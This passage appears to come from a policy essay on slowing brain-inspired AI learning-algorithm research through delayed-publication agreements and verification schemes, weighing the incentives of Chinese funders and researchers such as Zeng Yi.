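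**Participants.** Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to refuse money for mirror life, because a scientist turned down by one funder can apply to another. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there are ten possible funders, each with a 20 per cent chance of backing a given project. A scientist who can apply to all ten has an 89 per cent chance of getting money from at least one. If five funders join the agreement and refuse, that chance falls by only about a quarter, to 67 per cent. If eight join, it falls to 36 per cent.

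The obvious Chinese participants are the National Natural Science Foundation, the science ministry, the Institute of Automation and the brain science centre in Shanghai. Private firms such as Flourish would be harder to bring in because they don't need grants. But they want patents, and patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a firm that relied on patents would already accept a delay of about the right length. A firm that preferred trade secrets would have little reason to join unless its investors or the law required it.

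### Secrecy and checking

If Western scientists stopped publishing in order to slow China, they would find it harder to know what China was doing. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* argues that AI agreements based on trust are "sterile" without open access to scientific literature. CSET's own analysts learned most of what they know about the Chinese programme from published papers. If Western journals stopped carrying work on cortical learning, Chinese institutes would have an excuse to stop publishing theirs, and Chinese rules would allow it. China's regulation on ethics reviews calls for transparency, but under one clause institutions handle state secrets and "sensitive issues" separately (CSET, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*).

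A sudden stop in publication can also reveal that secret work is under way, even if it hides the details. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

Selective publication could ease the conflict, because inspectors and rivals mostly want different information. Inspectors want to know who is working on what, how large the experiments are and whether anything has passed a trigger, while rivals want the rule itself. The table shows one way to separate the two kinds of information.

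| Information | Value to an inspector | Value to a rival | Possible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, funder, brain region and question | High | Low | When the project starts |
| Number and size of training runs | High | Low | Every year |
| Recordings and wiring maps | Moderate | Moderate | At once, or after a short delay |
| Results on the agreed test | High | Moderate | To evaluators first |
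| New learning rule and code | Low, unless there is a dispute | Very high | After the delay, in full |

Brain recordings are the most doubtful candidate for restriction. A clever theorist might work out the brain's learning rule from them, but withholding them would also slow medicine and the study of innate drives. The MICrONS data is already public, so restricting new recordings would protect less than it seems to.

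Delaying publication, unlike permanent secrecy, lets anyone eventually compare a paper with what the laboratory told the other funders two years earlier. The hashes also allow checks before publication. Suppose an institute has registered 100 unpublished papers and 5 of them break the rules. A joint panel that opens 10 at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one that breaks the rules, and a panel that opens 30 has an 84 per cent chance.

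Someone determined to cheat would not register the paper, so checkers would have to track researchers instead. Few scientists can do this work, and most of them publish regularly, so a specialist who stopped publishing for two years without leaving the field would stand out. This check works only if such gaps are unusual, which is another reason to keep the amount of withheld research small. Western governments would also need to pay people to read the papers, since CSET says the United States and its allies still can't gather information in enough detail.

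None of these measures would work quickly. If a team could get from the algorithm to a very powerful AI within months, as Byrnes fears, a check that takes 18 months to work would come too late. In that case, the funders would have to rely on the early trigger and on knowing the scientists personally. Selective publication is much more useful if, as Greenblatt expects, that step takes years and needs large computing clusters.

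### Zeng Yi and other Chinese researchers

Zeng Yi has called for limits on AI more often than almost anyone else who builds brain-inspired systems. He led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which call for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told the UN Security Council that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. He also called for people to keep control of AI weapons.

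At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Zeng and Huang Tiejun joined Western scientists in a statement on red lines that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Huang had asked in 2019 why people should stop at human-level AI, so either his views had changed or he thought a superintelligence could respect such a line.

These statements cover what finished systems may do, or very large training runs, and none would restrict research on the cortex. Zeng would probably object to a limit specifically on brain-inspired research, since he believes that only an AI modelled on the structure and evolution of the brain can be truly beneficial. He has argued that outside supervision won't be enough and that a safe AI needs something like self-awareness and empathy. Byrnes similarly hopes for an AI with compassion, but he wants to understand the brain's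 drives before its learning rules, while Zeng is building the whole system at once.

A Western negotiator who told Zeng that his field was too dangerous would therefore probably lose a natural ally. It might go better to ask him which research should come first. He already says that giving a superintelligence reasons to protect people could take decades, which is close to saying that researchers should study those reasons before they make the learning algorithm efficient. Joint evaluation would also fit his record, and he knows many of the Western scientists who would take part. His influence over policy is harder to judge, since the Chinese government has let him speak abroad about extinction for years while funding more AI.

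### What Beijing would gain and lose

China would give up little current research. Based on a rough estimate from the 2021 call, the brain project spends about $3 million a year on learning algorithms. Most of its money goes to interfaces, chips, robots and medicine, which an agreement with this scope would not cover. In return, Chinese institutes would see Western notices, take part in evaluations, and get a promise that withheld results would be published within a year or two. Chinese scientists who rely on Western theory would be much better off with that promise than with indefinite Western secrecy.

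But they would be worse off than today, because Western laboratories now publish nearly everything immediately. Beijing has no reason to make concessions in return for a promise of later access unless it believes that Western scientists would otherwise stop publishing, and so far they have shown no sign of stopping.

China's larger loss would be a chance to escape American chip controls. An algorithm that needed only ten chips would help China more than the United States, so delay would hurt China more even if both sides delayed equally. Chinese officials might also suspect that Americans wanted the rule for that reason. Laboratories that work with the military would not welcome visits from foreign evaluators, and Beijing could keep those laboratories out of the agreement without saying so.

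China's leaders would like a part in writing the rules, preferably through the United Nations, a route Washington opposes. The mirror life campaign avoided that dispute by starting with scientists and national academies. A NeuroAI norm could start the same way, with a few funders exchanging notices and an agreed test of learning efficiency. Beijing could tolerate both and give up almost nothing, and it might not need to approve them formally.

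China would probably want something in return for delaying publication. The natural offer would be easier access to chips, which would make an algorithm that doesn't need them less valuable, but Washington tightened its chip controls again in November. Admitting Chinese students to Western laboratories that study innate drives would be a smaller and easier concession. The students would learn the part of neuroscience that Byrnes wants everyone to have, and some would take that knowledge back to China.
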